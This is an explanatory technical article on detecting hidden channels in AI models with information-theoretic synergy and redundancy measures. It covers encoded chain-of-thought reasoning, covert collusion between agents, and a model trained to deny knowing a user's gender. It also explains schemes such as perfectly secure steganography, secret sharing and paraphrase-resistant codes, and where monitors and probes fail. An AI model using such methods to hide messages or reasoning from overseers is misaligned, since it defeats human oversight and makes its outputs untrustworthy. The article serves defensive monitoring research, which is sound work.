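# Detecting hidden information channels in AI models with synergy and redundancy measures

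## What are hidden information channels, synergy and redundancy?

A hidden information channel is any route by which an AI model passes on or stores information that its overseers cannot read in the ordinary way. Overseers are the developers, auditors and automated systems that watch a model for misbehaviour. They monitor large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, mostly by reading the output. Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking text so that nobody suspects the message exists. To read it, the intended reader usually needs a key, such as a password or a private instruction, that the overseer lacks.

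Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, suggests a way to look for such channels. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID), which sorts the information that several variables carry about a target. Redundant information is present in each variable separately, unique information is present in only one, and synergy is available only from the variables in combination. A well-hidden message should be mostly synergy, because neither the text nor the key reveals anything about it alone. However, there is little direct evidence that this argument leads to working detectors.

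### Three places to hide information

The first place is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer. Encoded reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out there in a form a monitor cannot read. Suppose a model has to decide which of several weighted items to load into a bag with a weight limit. It tries several packings of its choice and keeps the best. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) uses the choice of packings to hide a second calculation. The first few items of each packing encode a binary number, with 1 for an item that goes in and 0 for one that stays out, so a packing that takes the first item, leaves the second and takes the third encodes 101, or five. From one packing to the next, these numbers can hold the running total of an unrelated sum, while the text looks like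 a slow search for the best load. The experiment used the model's visible answer, with the chain of thought switched off, as a stand-in for a real chain of thought.

Schulz and colleagues distinguish such disguised reasoning from steganographic messaging, in which a model hides a value it already has and computes nothing, and from reasoning in an obvious private code. Encoded reasoning in the broad sense includes both disguised reasoning and reasoning in an obvious code. They write that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed the disguised kind in a production model.

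The second case is covert signals between agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) simulated a market in which two sellers share a private instruction that serves as the key to their hidden signals. The second seller holds its asking price if the first seller's message begins with S, and lowers it if the message begins with L. "Supply looks steady" and "Looks like steady supply" would then mean the same thing to everyone else in the market, but would tell the second seller to do different things.

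In the third case, the model need not send a message to anyone. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, to answer questions about health, lifestyle and other topics as though the user were a woman. They also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. No training example or prompt stated the gender, so the model had to infer it from the pattern of correct answers. When a user asked directly, the model replied that it had no information. In examples picked for clarity, the researchers used tools that read the model's internal activity and found strong signals of the female gender during this denial.

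### What monitors and probes can see

A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's outputs or internal activity to catch misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews the actions another takes and the reasoning text that model uses to plan them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning along with other relevant information and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. Developers can also monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, although OpenAI has so far relied on the chain of thought as well, according to its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

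*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways that monitoring a model's chain of thought can fail. The chain of thought can omit information that the overseer needs, it can contain the information in a form that people and other models cannot easily understand, or the information can be clear but the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. Encoded reasoning belongs to the second type. If the text omits the information altogether, no analysis of the text will recover it, and the overseer has to look at the model's activations or behaviour.

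Whether a channel counts as hidden also depends on the monitor. The 2025 paper *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* uses a monitor that searches only for forbidden strings, so it misses any reasoning that doesn't contain them. The paper notes that a more powerful monitor might still catch such reasoning. But more powerful monitors can also fail. In Denamganaï's market, a language-model monitor that read only the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 runs, 20 of which used the secret letters. Another that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten runs with no collusion.

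A probe is a small predictor that takes a model's activations as input instead of its text. Training one requires a set of texts, the activations the model produces on them, and a label for each text giving the quantity the probe should predict. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which dates from work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the weights so that the scores match the labels. On new text, a score above some threshold raises an alarm.

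*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in Google's public models. Probes add little to the cost of running a model because they use activations it has already computed, whereas monitoring it with a second model of similar ability can double the cost of every conversation. The best probes performed about as well as a Gemini model reading the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

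Those probes are trained to detect harmful requests, but a probe can also be trained to recover a secret. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recover a hidden payload from the activations of a model that leaks it. Training such a probe requires labels. A researcher who planted the secret can supply them, but an overseer examining an unfamiliar model must first guess what the secret might be about.

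### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much of a secret a message or an activation carries, one needs a unit. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare outcome is more surprising than a common one. Entropy is the average surprise of a variable, and it measures how uncertain someone is before looking:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since most tosses go as expected, and a coin with two heads has none.

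Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable, on average, that comes from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in Y once X is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so X carries as many bits about Y as Y does about X. It equals zero if and only if the two variables are independent. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, contrast this property with ordinary correlation, which mainly detects linear or at least monotonic relationships. This generality is useful when searching for an unknown code, but mutual information also includes information that no real reader could extract with the computing power available.

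Conditional mutual information measures how much X adds for someone who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

It can be smaller than I(X;Y), because Z may already supply what X has to offer. It can also be larger, and this is what happens when Z is the key that makes X readable. A chain rule ties the quantities together. The information in two sources equals what the first carries plus what the second adds to it:

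I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y|X1)

### Splitting information between two sources

Liardi and colleagues use letters to illustrate the gap in these classical measures. In one case, someone sends an encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it, and neither is useful alone. In the other, someone sends two copies of the same unencrypted letter, and either is enough. The recipient of both letters learns the whole message in each case, but no single classical quantity distinguishes complementary information from repeated information.

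PID names the parts. X1 and X2 are the sources, the variables that carry the information, and Y is the target, the variable the information is about. With Red for redundancy, Un1 and Un2 for the unique information in each source, and Syn for synergy:

I(X1;Y) = Red + Un1

I(X2;Y) = Red + Un2

I(X1,X2;Y) = Red + Un1 + Un2 + Syn

Subtracting the first line from the third and applying the chain rule gives I(X2;Y|X1) = Un2 + Syn. The information that the second source adds to the first is therefore the sum of the information available only from the second source and the information available only from both sources together. Data can determine this sum but not how much each term contributes to it.

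The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which anyone with enough data can compute. The central difficulty is that there are "three equations and four unknowns", as Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. A further definition has to supply one of the parts, usually redundancy, and the other three then follow by subtraction.

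An example from Williams and Beer shows how loosely the three equations constrain redundancy and synergy. The target takes the value 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. One source reveals only whether the value is 2, and the other only whether it is 1. Each source alone carries 0.918 bits about the target, and together they determine it, so jointly they carry 1.585 bits. Any redundancy between 0.252 and 0.918 bits satisfies the equations without making any part negative, so the synergy can be anything from 0 to 0.667 bits.

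Williams and Beer fill this gap with a rule for measuring redundancy. For each value of the target, they take the smaller amount of information that either source provides about it, then average these amounts over the target's values. In this example, the rule gives a redundancy of 0.585 bits and leaves a third of a bit for each of the other parts. Other researchers soon objected to the rule, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition, with no consensus on which is best.

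### One secret bit, hidden and repeated

In some clear cases, the choice of rule hardly matters. For example, let S be a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let K be a key bit set by a separate fair coin toss. The message is M = S XOR K, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The intended reader, who has K, recovers S by computing M XOR K.

Suppose an overseer sees M = 1. Either the secret S was 1 and the key K was 0, or S was 0 and K was 1, and the two cases are equally likely. Seeing M = 0 leaves the overseer equally unsure. The uncertainty about S is 1 bit both before and after the overseer sees M, so I(M;S) = 1 − 1 = 0. The key came from a coin toss independent of the secret, so I(K;S) = 0 as well. A reader who has both M and K has no uncertainty about S, so I(M,K;S) = 1 − 0 = 1.

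With these numbers, the first two equations make redundancy plus unique information equal zero for each source. If no part can be negative (some later definitions do allow it), the redundancy and both unique parts are zero, and the third equation gives Syn = 1, so the whole bit is synergy. Westphal and colleagues work through the same example, but they define synergy as the joint information minus the sum of the information each source gives alone. By the equations above, that difference equals Syn − Red, so it matches the synergy here only because the redundancy is zero.

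The model could instead encode the same bit in each of two words. If S is 1, it picks "begin" over "start" in one sentence and "large" over "big" in the next. If S is 0, it makes the opposite choice both times. Each word carries 1 bit about S, and the two together still carry only 1 bit, because S is a single bit. The second word adds nothing to the first, so Un2 + Syn = 0. The first word likewise adds nothing to the second, so Un1 + Syn = 0, which leaves Red = 1.

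Real keys can be less random than a fair coin. If K is 0 nine times in ten, the message usually equals the secret, and M alone carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about S. K alone still carries no information about S, so there is no redundancy. The 0.53 bits are therefore unique to the message, and the remaining 0.47 bits are synergy.

| Sources | First alone | Second alone | Both | Red | Un1 | Un2 | Syn |
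|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message and fair key | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Message and lopsided key | 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Two words, same bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed code, such as the S and L convention in the market, is the extreme case of a lopsided key. An outsider who recorded enough first letters and the moves they stood for would find the link between them without seeing the private instruction.

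Repeating the bit in two words lets the message survive if an editor replaces one of them. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a general trade-off, in which redundancy gives robustness and synergy is fragile, since losing a single source can destroy it. But synergy is better for concealment, because a test on M alone finds nothing, while a test on either of the repeated words finds a perfect match with the secret.

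Ordinary tests examine one variable at a time, such as a message, a word or a single activation. Synergy is the part of the information that these tests miss, so a detector that measured it might find a hidden message that can't be detected in any one variable.

Probes read thousands of activations at once, but a linear probe only adds up their separate contributions. Given both M and K, its scores for the two cases in which S is 1 have the same total as its scores for the two cases in which S is 0, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. A probe with a nonlinear step can separate them if both bits are among its inputs.

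That proviso is hard to meet. With a fair key, M is independent of S however much data or computing power the overseer has, so the overseer needs K or something that depends on K. Denamganaï makes a corresponding point about agents, that evidence of a secure code has to come from something the message does not determine, such as what the partner does next. Concealed knowledge may call for a different test. A fact that a model refuses to state need not be split between variables, and if it is represented openly in the activations, an ordinary probe could find it and a search for synergy would add nothing.

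## Why would a hidden message appear as synergy?

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, treated hidden messages as part of cryptography. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) lists concealment, such as invisible ink or a message placed in innocent text, as one of three general types of secrecy system. Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues point out in *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) that synergy, redundancy and unique information are all implicit in the cryptography that grew out of information theory. The link takes only a few lines to derive and extends the example of the single XOR bit to secrets of any length.

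### From secrecy to synergy

Let S be the secret, M the text that carries it and K the key. An ideal hidden message meets three conditions:

- I(S;M) = 0. The text alone tells the overseer nothing about the secret.
- H(S|M,K) = 0. A reader who has both the text and the key has no uncertainty left.
- I(S;K) = 0. The key is independent of the secret.

Now take S as the target and M and K as the sources. As with the single XOR bit, neither source carries any information alone, so if no part can be negative, the redundancy (Red) and the information unique to the text (Un_M) and to the key (Un_K) are all zero. The two sources together carry I(M,K;S) = H(S) − H(S|M,K) = H(S), and the only part left to account for it is the synergy:

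Syn = H(S)

A random 32-bit secret therefore gives 32 bits of synergy under every definition with non-negative parts. Definitions that allow negative parts can give a different amount, because the equations then require only that synergy exceed redundancy by H(S) (Syn = H(S) + Red).

The key has to be long enough. Given the text, the key supplies all of the information about the secret, and it can't supply more bits than its own entropy. So the synergy is at most H(K), and perfect secrecy needs a key with at least as much entropy as the secret. Suppose a sender hides two independent fair bits with a single key bit, sending S1 XOR K and S2 XOR K. An overseer who sees that the two transmitted bits match knows that the two secret bits match as well. That is 1 bit of leaked information, and only 1 of the 2 secret bits is synergy. (Practical ciphers stretch short keys much further, but they are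 secure only against readers with limited computing power.)

The general leaky case works the same way. If the key is still independent of the secret, Red and Un_K remain zero. Whatever the text leaks is unique to the text, so Un_M = I(S;M), and

Syn = H(S) − I(S;M)

This explains the 0.47 bits in the example of the lopsided key. If the intended reader also makes mistakes, the remaining uncertainty H(S|M,K) is also subtracted from the synergy. The key of a fixed code, like the S and L convention in the market, has no entropy, so the code produces no synergy. A search for synergy is therefore useful only against better-hidden channels. Westphal and colleagues prove a related result for a model's activations, under further assumptions.

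The amount of synergy also depends on the choice of sources. If one source is everything the intended reader has (M and K together) and the other is what the overseer has (M alone), the same secret is unique information and there is no synergy. Banerjee and colleagues show that one version of unique information sets an upper limit on how fast two parties can build a shared key when one sends the other a message that an eavesdropper can read. James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), in *Unique Information and Secret Key Agreement*, use such rates to test rival definitions and find inconsistencies with synergy.

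This matters for AI agents because they may not need to agree on a key in advance. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, two parties each see a number from 0 to 3. Half the time the numbers are low (0 or 1) and independent, and half the time they are high (2 or 3) and identical. An eavesdropper sees one bit, which is the XOR of the two numbers when they are low and shows whether both are 2 or 3 when they are high. Both parties know whether the numbers are low or high, but the eavesdropper can't tell from that bit, so the parties can use this shared knowledge as a 1-bit secret key.

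### Secrets split into shares

A sender can also divide a secret among several messages. Cryptographers call this secret sharing: each participant gets a share, and only authorized groups can reconstruct the secret. Rauh (2017), in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information*, gives a scheme in which any two of three shares are enough. Let S, Y1, Y2 and Y3 be independent fair bits, and hand out two bits per share:

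| Share | First bit | Second bit | Values if S = 1 and Y1, Y2, Y3 = 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y1 | Y2 XOR S | 0, 0 |
| B | Y2 | Y3 XOR S | 1, 0 |
| C | Y3 | Y1 XOR S | 1, 1 |

Someone who holds only A has two random bits that are independent of S. If they also have B, they learn Y2 and can undo the XOR to recover S (0 XOR 1 = 1). B and C together reveal S in the same way through Y3, and C and A do so through Y1.

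With two shares as the sources, the secret is 1 bit of pure synergy. With all three as the sources, each pair provides the same bit, so the information is synergistic within a pair and redundant across pairs. Partial information decomposition divides the information from three sources into 18 parts, and the whole bit belongs to the part for this case.

A detector that looks only for information requiring all three shares will miss such a message, because two are enough. If the sender instead uses three bits whose XOR is the secret, every pair looks random and only the full set reveals anything. An overseer who doesn't know how the sender split the message has to check groups of every size.

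Rauh proposed that decompositions should reproduce these schemes. In a perfect scheme, every group knows either all of the secret or none of it, so a decomposition should put all of H(S) in the one part that matches the scheme and zero everywhere else. Rauh proved that any redundancy measure obeying Williams and Beer's axioms gives this result.

The rule can be extended naturally to participants who hold shares of two independent secrets, with each secret counting only for the groups that can reconstruct it. Rauh showed that this extension conflicts with non-negative parts. Take two independent fair bits X1 and X2, let X3 be their XOR, and let the target be all three bits together. The target has only 2 bits of entropy, because any two of the bits fix the third. X1 can be read directly or computed from X2 and X3, which makes 1 bit of shared information. The same goes for X2 and X3. Under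 the extended rule, independent bits have nothing in common, so these are three separate parts of 1 bit each. They add up to 3 bits, but the total is only 2, so some other part has to be −1 bit or lower. Rauh finds negative parts hard to interpret and suggests that the framework may be missing some kinds of redundancy. A detector can therefore rely on the result for a single secret and an independent key, but that result doesn't automatically carry over to cases where several secrets are interdependent.

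### Surviving a paraphrase

An overseer can have another model paraphrase the text before it reaches the reader. Suppose the sender encrypts one bit as E = S XOR K and hides E in a choice between two synonyms. If the paraphraser flips that choice one time in five, the reader gets the wrong bit 20% of the time. If the sender repeats E across several such choices and the reader takes the majority, the error rate falls to 10.4% with three choices and 5.8% with five, assuming independent flips.

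This adds redundancy without removing the synergy. No word reveals the secret by itself, but each gives much the same information about it when combined with the key. However, the overseer might notice the repetition even without the key, because words that all encode E vary together. Across many texts, "begin" might appear suspiciously often with "large". The sender can avoid this by encrypting each copy with a fresh key bit, which makes the words independent, but three copies of a 1-bit secret then require 3 bits of key.

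Paraphrasing also preserves the text's meaning. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) consider it an insufficient defence for this reason, and add that it often makes models worse at their tasks. A sender could hide bits in the choice or order of points, and a faithful paraphrase would keep many of them.

### Synergy without secrecy

The derivation shows that a well-hidden message is synergistic, but synergy does not imply a hidden message. For example, a report might give a verdict in one of four equally common phrases: "clearly guilty", "not innocent", "not guilty" or "clearly innocent". Neither the adjective nor the word before it gives any information about the verdict on its own, but together they determine it. This is 1 bit of pure synergy, as with the message and the fair key, yet nothing is hidden. Similarly, if two digits are random, neither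 one alone gives any information about the last digit of their sum, but together they determine it, which is 3.32 bits of synergy.

Real language is less balanced than this, but researchers have found synergy there too. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) completed the sentence "this movie is" in several ways and split up each word's effect on a sentiment classifier's score. "Not bad" showed strong synergy, because the words together mean something different from either alone. "Horribly bad" showed redundancy, and in "really bad" the effect was unique to "bad". *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measured information rather than effects on a score, using arguments where two premises support a claim. On average, the premises carried 0.32 bits per token of synergy about the claim and 0.63 bits of redundancy.

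Synergy is also normal inside language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) recorded the activity of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, while models wrote 100-token responses. Pairs of heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic. Riedl and Rosas note that networks with random weights lack this pattern, so models acquire it in training. They also note that removing the synergistic heads disproportionately harms performance on complex tasks. A high synergy score in a model's activations may therefore mean only that the model is doing something difficult.

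Synergy also can't be used to distinguish a key from noise. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) illustrates synergy with the same XOR calculation, but with random noise in place of the key, and the answer is again 1 bit. A message is hidden because the intended reader has one of the sources and the overseer does not, and the synergy score doesn't measure who has which source.

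### What a defender can compute

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) models a text as a public component plus an encrypted payload. It assumes that the intended reader and the monitor are equally able to read the public component and differ only in their access to the key. A defender in the monitor's position usually lacks the key and often the secret too, but both are variables in the synergy formula. Calculating synergy requires their values for many texts, because mutual information is an average that can't be determined from a single message.

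| Defender has | What the defender can compute | Result for an ideal hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and key | I(S;M), I(S;K), I(S;M,K) and so the synergy | Syn = H(S) |
| Secret only | I(S;M) | 0 |
| Key only | I(M;K), and the decoded message if the code is known | I(M;K) = 0 if the sender XORs uniformly random secret bits with the key |
| Neither | Statistics of the text | Depends on how closely the text matches ordinary text |

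A defender with both the secret and the key can do the full calculation but has little need to, because decoding the message is simpler when the code is known. The calculation is more useful when the code is unknown, or when researchers have planted a secret to test their detector.

A company worried about leaks of its own data could realistically have the secret but not the key. It can test whether its secrets predict the text, which would expose a crude code but not a good one. It can also try possible keys, such as the time of day or an earlier message, but if it tries enough of them, some will appear to work by chance. Otherwise, it can look inside the model, as Westphal and colleagues do with their probes, because the model must combine the secret with the key to write the text.

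A defender might instead find the key, for instance in a private instruction shared by two agents, without knowing what they used it for. A defender who also knows the code can decode the text and check whether the result makes sense. Without the code, patterns in the secret can still reveal that a message is there. Suppose each secret bit is 1 nine times in ten, and each key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Then the transmitted bit usually differs from the key bit, and the two share 0.53 bits of information. A careful sender would compress the secret first to remove such patterns.

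A defender who has neither the secret nor the key can still compute synergy between words, but only about a visible target, such as the next word or the partner's next action. Synergy about the next word is a property of the language, so it provides evidence of a hidden message only if the message has changed how the words go together.

### When the text matches ordinary text exactly

A good enough sender can avoid any such change. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, work with a definition of security that Christian Cachin proposed in 1998. It compares the distribution of ordinary text C with that of text containing a hidden message, M, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

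D(C‖M) = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x)/P_M(x))

The divergence is zero only if every possible text x is as likely with a hidden message as without one. The method is then perfectly secure, and no statistical test can reliably detect the message, as Wang and Moulin also stress in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. A detector turns each text into a score, and if the texts have the same distribution, so do the scores. Any threshold that catches 30% of the hidden messages therefore also flags 30% of the innocent texts. This holds for every measure of synergy among the words, however well it is defined and however large the sample, provided that successive messages also look as independent of each other as ordinary texts would.

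The method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues first encrypts the secret with the key, so that it looks like random bits. It then uses these bits to choose each token without changing the token's overall probability. Suppose a language model would write "begin" with probability 3/4 and "start" with probability 1/4. If the encrypted bit is 0, the sender writes "begin". If it is 1, the sender picks one of the two words with equal probability. "Begin" still appears with probability 3/4. A receiver who sees "start" knows that the bit was 1. One who sees "begin" knows only that the bit was 0 with probability 2/3, and needs later words to determine it. On average, this word carries 0.31 bits of the encrypted message.

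A coupling is a joint distribution that keeps both sets of probabilities intact. The paper proves that a method is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling produces it. The couplings with the least joint entropy transmit the most information to a reader with the key. By the derivation above, that information is all synergy, so the most efficient perfectly secure method also puts the most synergy into a text. None of that synergy is visible in the text alone.

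Language models can come very close to this ideal. Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, used a different coding method with GPT-2, an early language model, and measured a divergence of about 0.00000006 bits from the model's own distribution. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, also using GPT-2, reduced the divergence to the level of numerical rounding error. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that their method makes some decoding errors and needs a lot of computation for each token.

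Ziegler and colleagues point out that text can match a model's distribution and still differ from human language. That difference would help someone looking for hidden messages in supposedly human writing. It is of little help to the overseer of an AI model, because the model's output without hidden messages comes from the same distribution.

The sender's requirements are a bigger obstacle. According to Motwani and colleagues, the two sides must share a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message, used only once) and agree on the encoding and on how randomly the model picks its tokens. A model doing this unaided would also have to store the pad, simulate its own token probabilities and compute the coupling at least approximately. The models they tested in 2024 had only limited abilities of this kind. In Ziegler's and Schroeder de Witt's experiments, ordinary software did the encoding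 and used the language model only as a source of probabilities. A model that did the encoding internally would have to represent the key or the encrypted bits somewhere in its activations, and the proof of undetectability does not cover activations.

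## Which definition of synergy should a detector use?

Researchers who plant a secret in a model have every variable they need to calculate synergy, but they must still choose a definition. For a secret hidden with an independent key, every definition with non-negative parts gives the same answer. But real messages also carry ordinary content, and when the target includes some of it, the definitions can give different answers about whether anything is hidden.

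### Four definitions

Williams and Beer set out to replace interaction information, which is the joint information minus the sum of the single informations. A positive value means that synergy exceeds redundancy and a negative value means the reverse, so large amounts of both can cancel to zero. They wanted separate amounts that are never negative. Their measure, I_min, is the rule already applied to their three-value example. In symbols, the information that a source X gives about one particular value y of the target is

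I(X;Y=y) = Σₓ p(x|y) log₂(p(y|x)/p(y))

and the redundancy is the average of the smaller amounts:

Red = Σ_y p(y) min(I(X1;Y=y), I(X2;Y=y))

The best-known objection to I_min is that it compares how much information each source gives about the target, without checking whether it is the same information. Suppose the sources are two separate coin tosses and the target is the pair of results. Each toss gives 1 bit about every pair, so I_min counts 1 bit as redundant, although the tosses have nothing in common. Liardi and colleagues trace this objection to Harder and colleagues, who proposed the identity property in response. It requires that when the target is a copy of both sources, the redundancy equals the mutual information between the sources, which is zero for separate tosses.

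Most early measures covered only discrete variables. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, introduced minimum mutual information (MMI) for Gaussian, or normally distributed, ones:

Red = min(I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y))

If all the variables are Gaussian and the target is a single number, MMI gives the same results as I_min and several other measures. It is popular because it needs only the mutual information between each of the two sources and the target. In other settings, the objection to I_min also applies to MMI, although Riedl and Rosas note that it still works as an upper bound on redundancy.

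BROJA is named after the initials of its five authors. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) wanted a measure with a practical meaning, and theirs also satisfies the identity property. Its practical meaning comes from a scenario in which two people each see one source and choose an action whose reward depends on the target. *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021) explains that the first person's source has no unique information if the second person can do at least as well whatever the possible actions, the rewards and the probabilities of the target's values.

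To calculate BROJA, one considers every joint distribution Q that keeps each source's relationship with the target but may change the relationship between the sources. Writing I_Q for mutual information under Q, the synergy is

Syn = I(X1,X2;Y) − min_Q I_Q(X1,X2;Y)

This is the most information that one can destroy by changing only how the two sources go together.

The fourth measure, shared exclusions, is pointwise, which means that it scores each observed outcome and then averages the scores. Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral proposed it in 2021 as a measure that varies smoothly with the probabilities. Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, gives the formula. Suppose the sources take the values x1 and x2 and the target takes the value y. The redundancy is what someone would learn about y from knowing only that at least one source has its observed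 value:

Red = average of log₂(p(y | X1=x1 or X2=x2)/p(y))

This redundancy can be negative. In the earlier encrypted-bit example, suppose the message, the key and the secret are all 0. Someone who knows only that at least one of the message and the key is 0 has three equally likely cases left, and the secret is 0 in one of them. The probability of the true value has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. The three equations then give 0.585 bits of unique information to each source and only 0.415 bits of synergy, although the whole bit is hidden. Supporters of the measure interpret negative values as misinformation.

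Liardi and colleagues compared 19 measures, including these four, on about 20 mathematical properties and found that roughly a quarter of the properties capture the main differences. The first split separates three pointwise measures, including shared exclusions, from the rest because their redundancy can be negative. Among the others, I_min, MMI and one more measure form a tight cluster. These three keep all parts non-negative for any number of sources, but they wrongly assign redundancy to separate coin tosses. BROJA belongs to a neighbouring cluster that avoids this mistake but handles only two sources. It satisfies 16 of the properties, more than any other measure, although some properties may matter much more than others for a detector.

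### Two systems with the same totals

Let A, B and K be independent fair bits. In both of the following systems, the target is the pair (A, B).

- **System 1:** The sources are (A, K) and (A, B XOR K). For example, two agents both mention a public fact A. One of them also includes a key bit, and the other includes an encrypted copy of B.
- **System 2:** The sources are A and B. One agent openly states A and the other openly states B.

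In System 1, a reader with either source alone learns A, which is 1 bit, but nothing about B. A reader with both sources can also decrypt B, for a total of 2 bits. In System 2, each source again carries 1 bit and the two together carry 2. A good detector should find 1 bit of synergy in System 1 and none in System 2.

MMI can't distinguish the two systems, because it depends only on these three totals. In both systems, its redundancy is min(1, 1) = 1 bit, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. This is correct for System 1 but a false alarm for System 2. I_min gives the same false alarm, because every source in both systems raises the probability of the true target value from 1/4 to 1/2.

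BROJA gives the correct synergy for both systems. In System 1, the encrypted bit can be replaced with a fresh coin toss without changing either source's relationship with the target. The two sources together then reveal only A, so the joint information falls from 2 bits to 1 and the synergy is 1 bit. In System 2, the target determines both sources exactly, so no other joint distribution preserves each source's relationship with the target. The joint information therefore stays at 2 bits and the synergy is zero.

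Shared exclusions gives the two systems the same score. In both, knowing that at least one source has its observed value raises the probability of the true target value from 1/4 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the same redundancy for System 2. The synergy in both systems is also 0.415 bits, the same as for the encrypted bit on its own.

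System 2 arises easily in practice. Riedl and Rosas describe a test for groups of agents in which the sources are the current states of two agents and the target is their joint next state. Two agents that never communicate and each repeat their own last move form System 2, so they show synergy under MMI. The group experiments that Riedl and Rosas discuss used MMI, but they included a baseline that accounts for each agent's tendency to repeat itself, and the results also held with a second redundancy measure.

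BROJA succeeds here because it is additive, meaning that the redundancies of independent subsystems add up, and therefore so do their synergies. System 2 consists of two such subsystems, one in which only the first source carries information and one in which only the second does. Neither contains any synergy, so the whole shouldn't either. System 1 combines a public bit, which has no synergy, with an encrypted bit, which has 1 bit of synergy, so the total should be 1 bit. According to Liardi and colleagues, I_min, MMI and shared exclusions are not additive. Additivity would be useful in a detector that reads long texts on many unrelated topics.

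### The range of possible answers

The three equations limit how far non-negative definitions can disagree. Rearranging them gives

Syn = Red + I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y)

The last three terms are the interaction information. Since neither redundancy nor synergy can be negative, the synergy is at least the interaction information and at least zero. Since neither unique part can be negative, the redundancy is at most the smaller of the two single informations. Together these give

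max(0, I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y)) ≤ Syn ≤ I(X1,X2;Y) − max(I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y))

In both systems the range runs from 0 to 1 bit. MMI always gives the top of the range because it sets redundancy as high as the equations allow. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) proves that every value in the range belongs to some valid non-negative decomposition, so the three totals alone can't narrow the range further.

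They also show that the width of the range is the smallest of four quantities: the information each source carries about the target alone, and the information each adds once the other is known. The width is therefore zero if either source alone carries nothing about the target. The choice of definition didn't matter in the earlier derivation because an independent key carries nothing about the secret. If a flawed key carries 0.01 bits about the secret, non-negative definitions can differ by at most 0.01 bits.

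When mutual information allows a range of synergy values, BROJA never gives more synergy than I_min, and I_min never gives more than MMI. In Williams and Beer's example of a target with three values, BROJA gives no synergy, I_min gives 0.333 bits and MMI gives 0.667. If the target is instead 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1, the range runs from 0.189 to 0.5 bits, and all three definitions give 0.5.

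BROJA can also raise a false alarm. Suppose one of two agents, chosen at random each time, openly states a fair bit while the other stays silent. Each agent alone carries half a bit on average, and together they carry 1 bit. James and colleagues examine a distribution of this kind. Because each agent has the same relationship with the target, BROJA can rearrange them so that both speak at the same times. This lowers the joint information to half a bit, and BROJA counts the lost half bit as synergy, although neither agent has encrypted anything.

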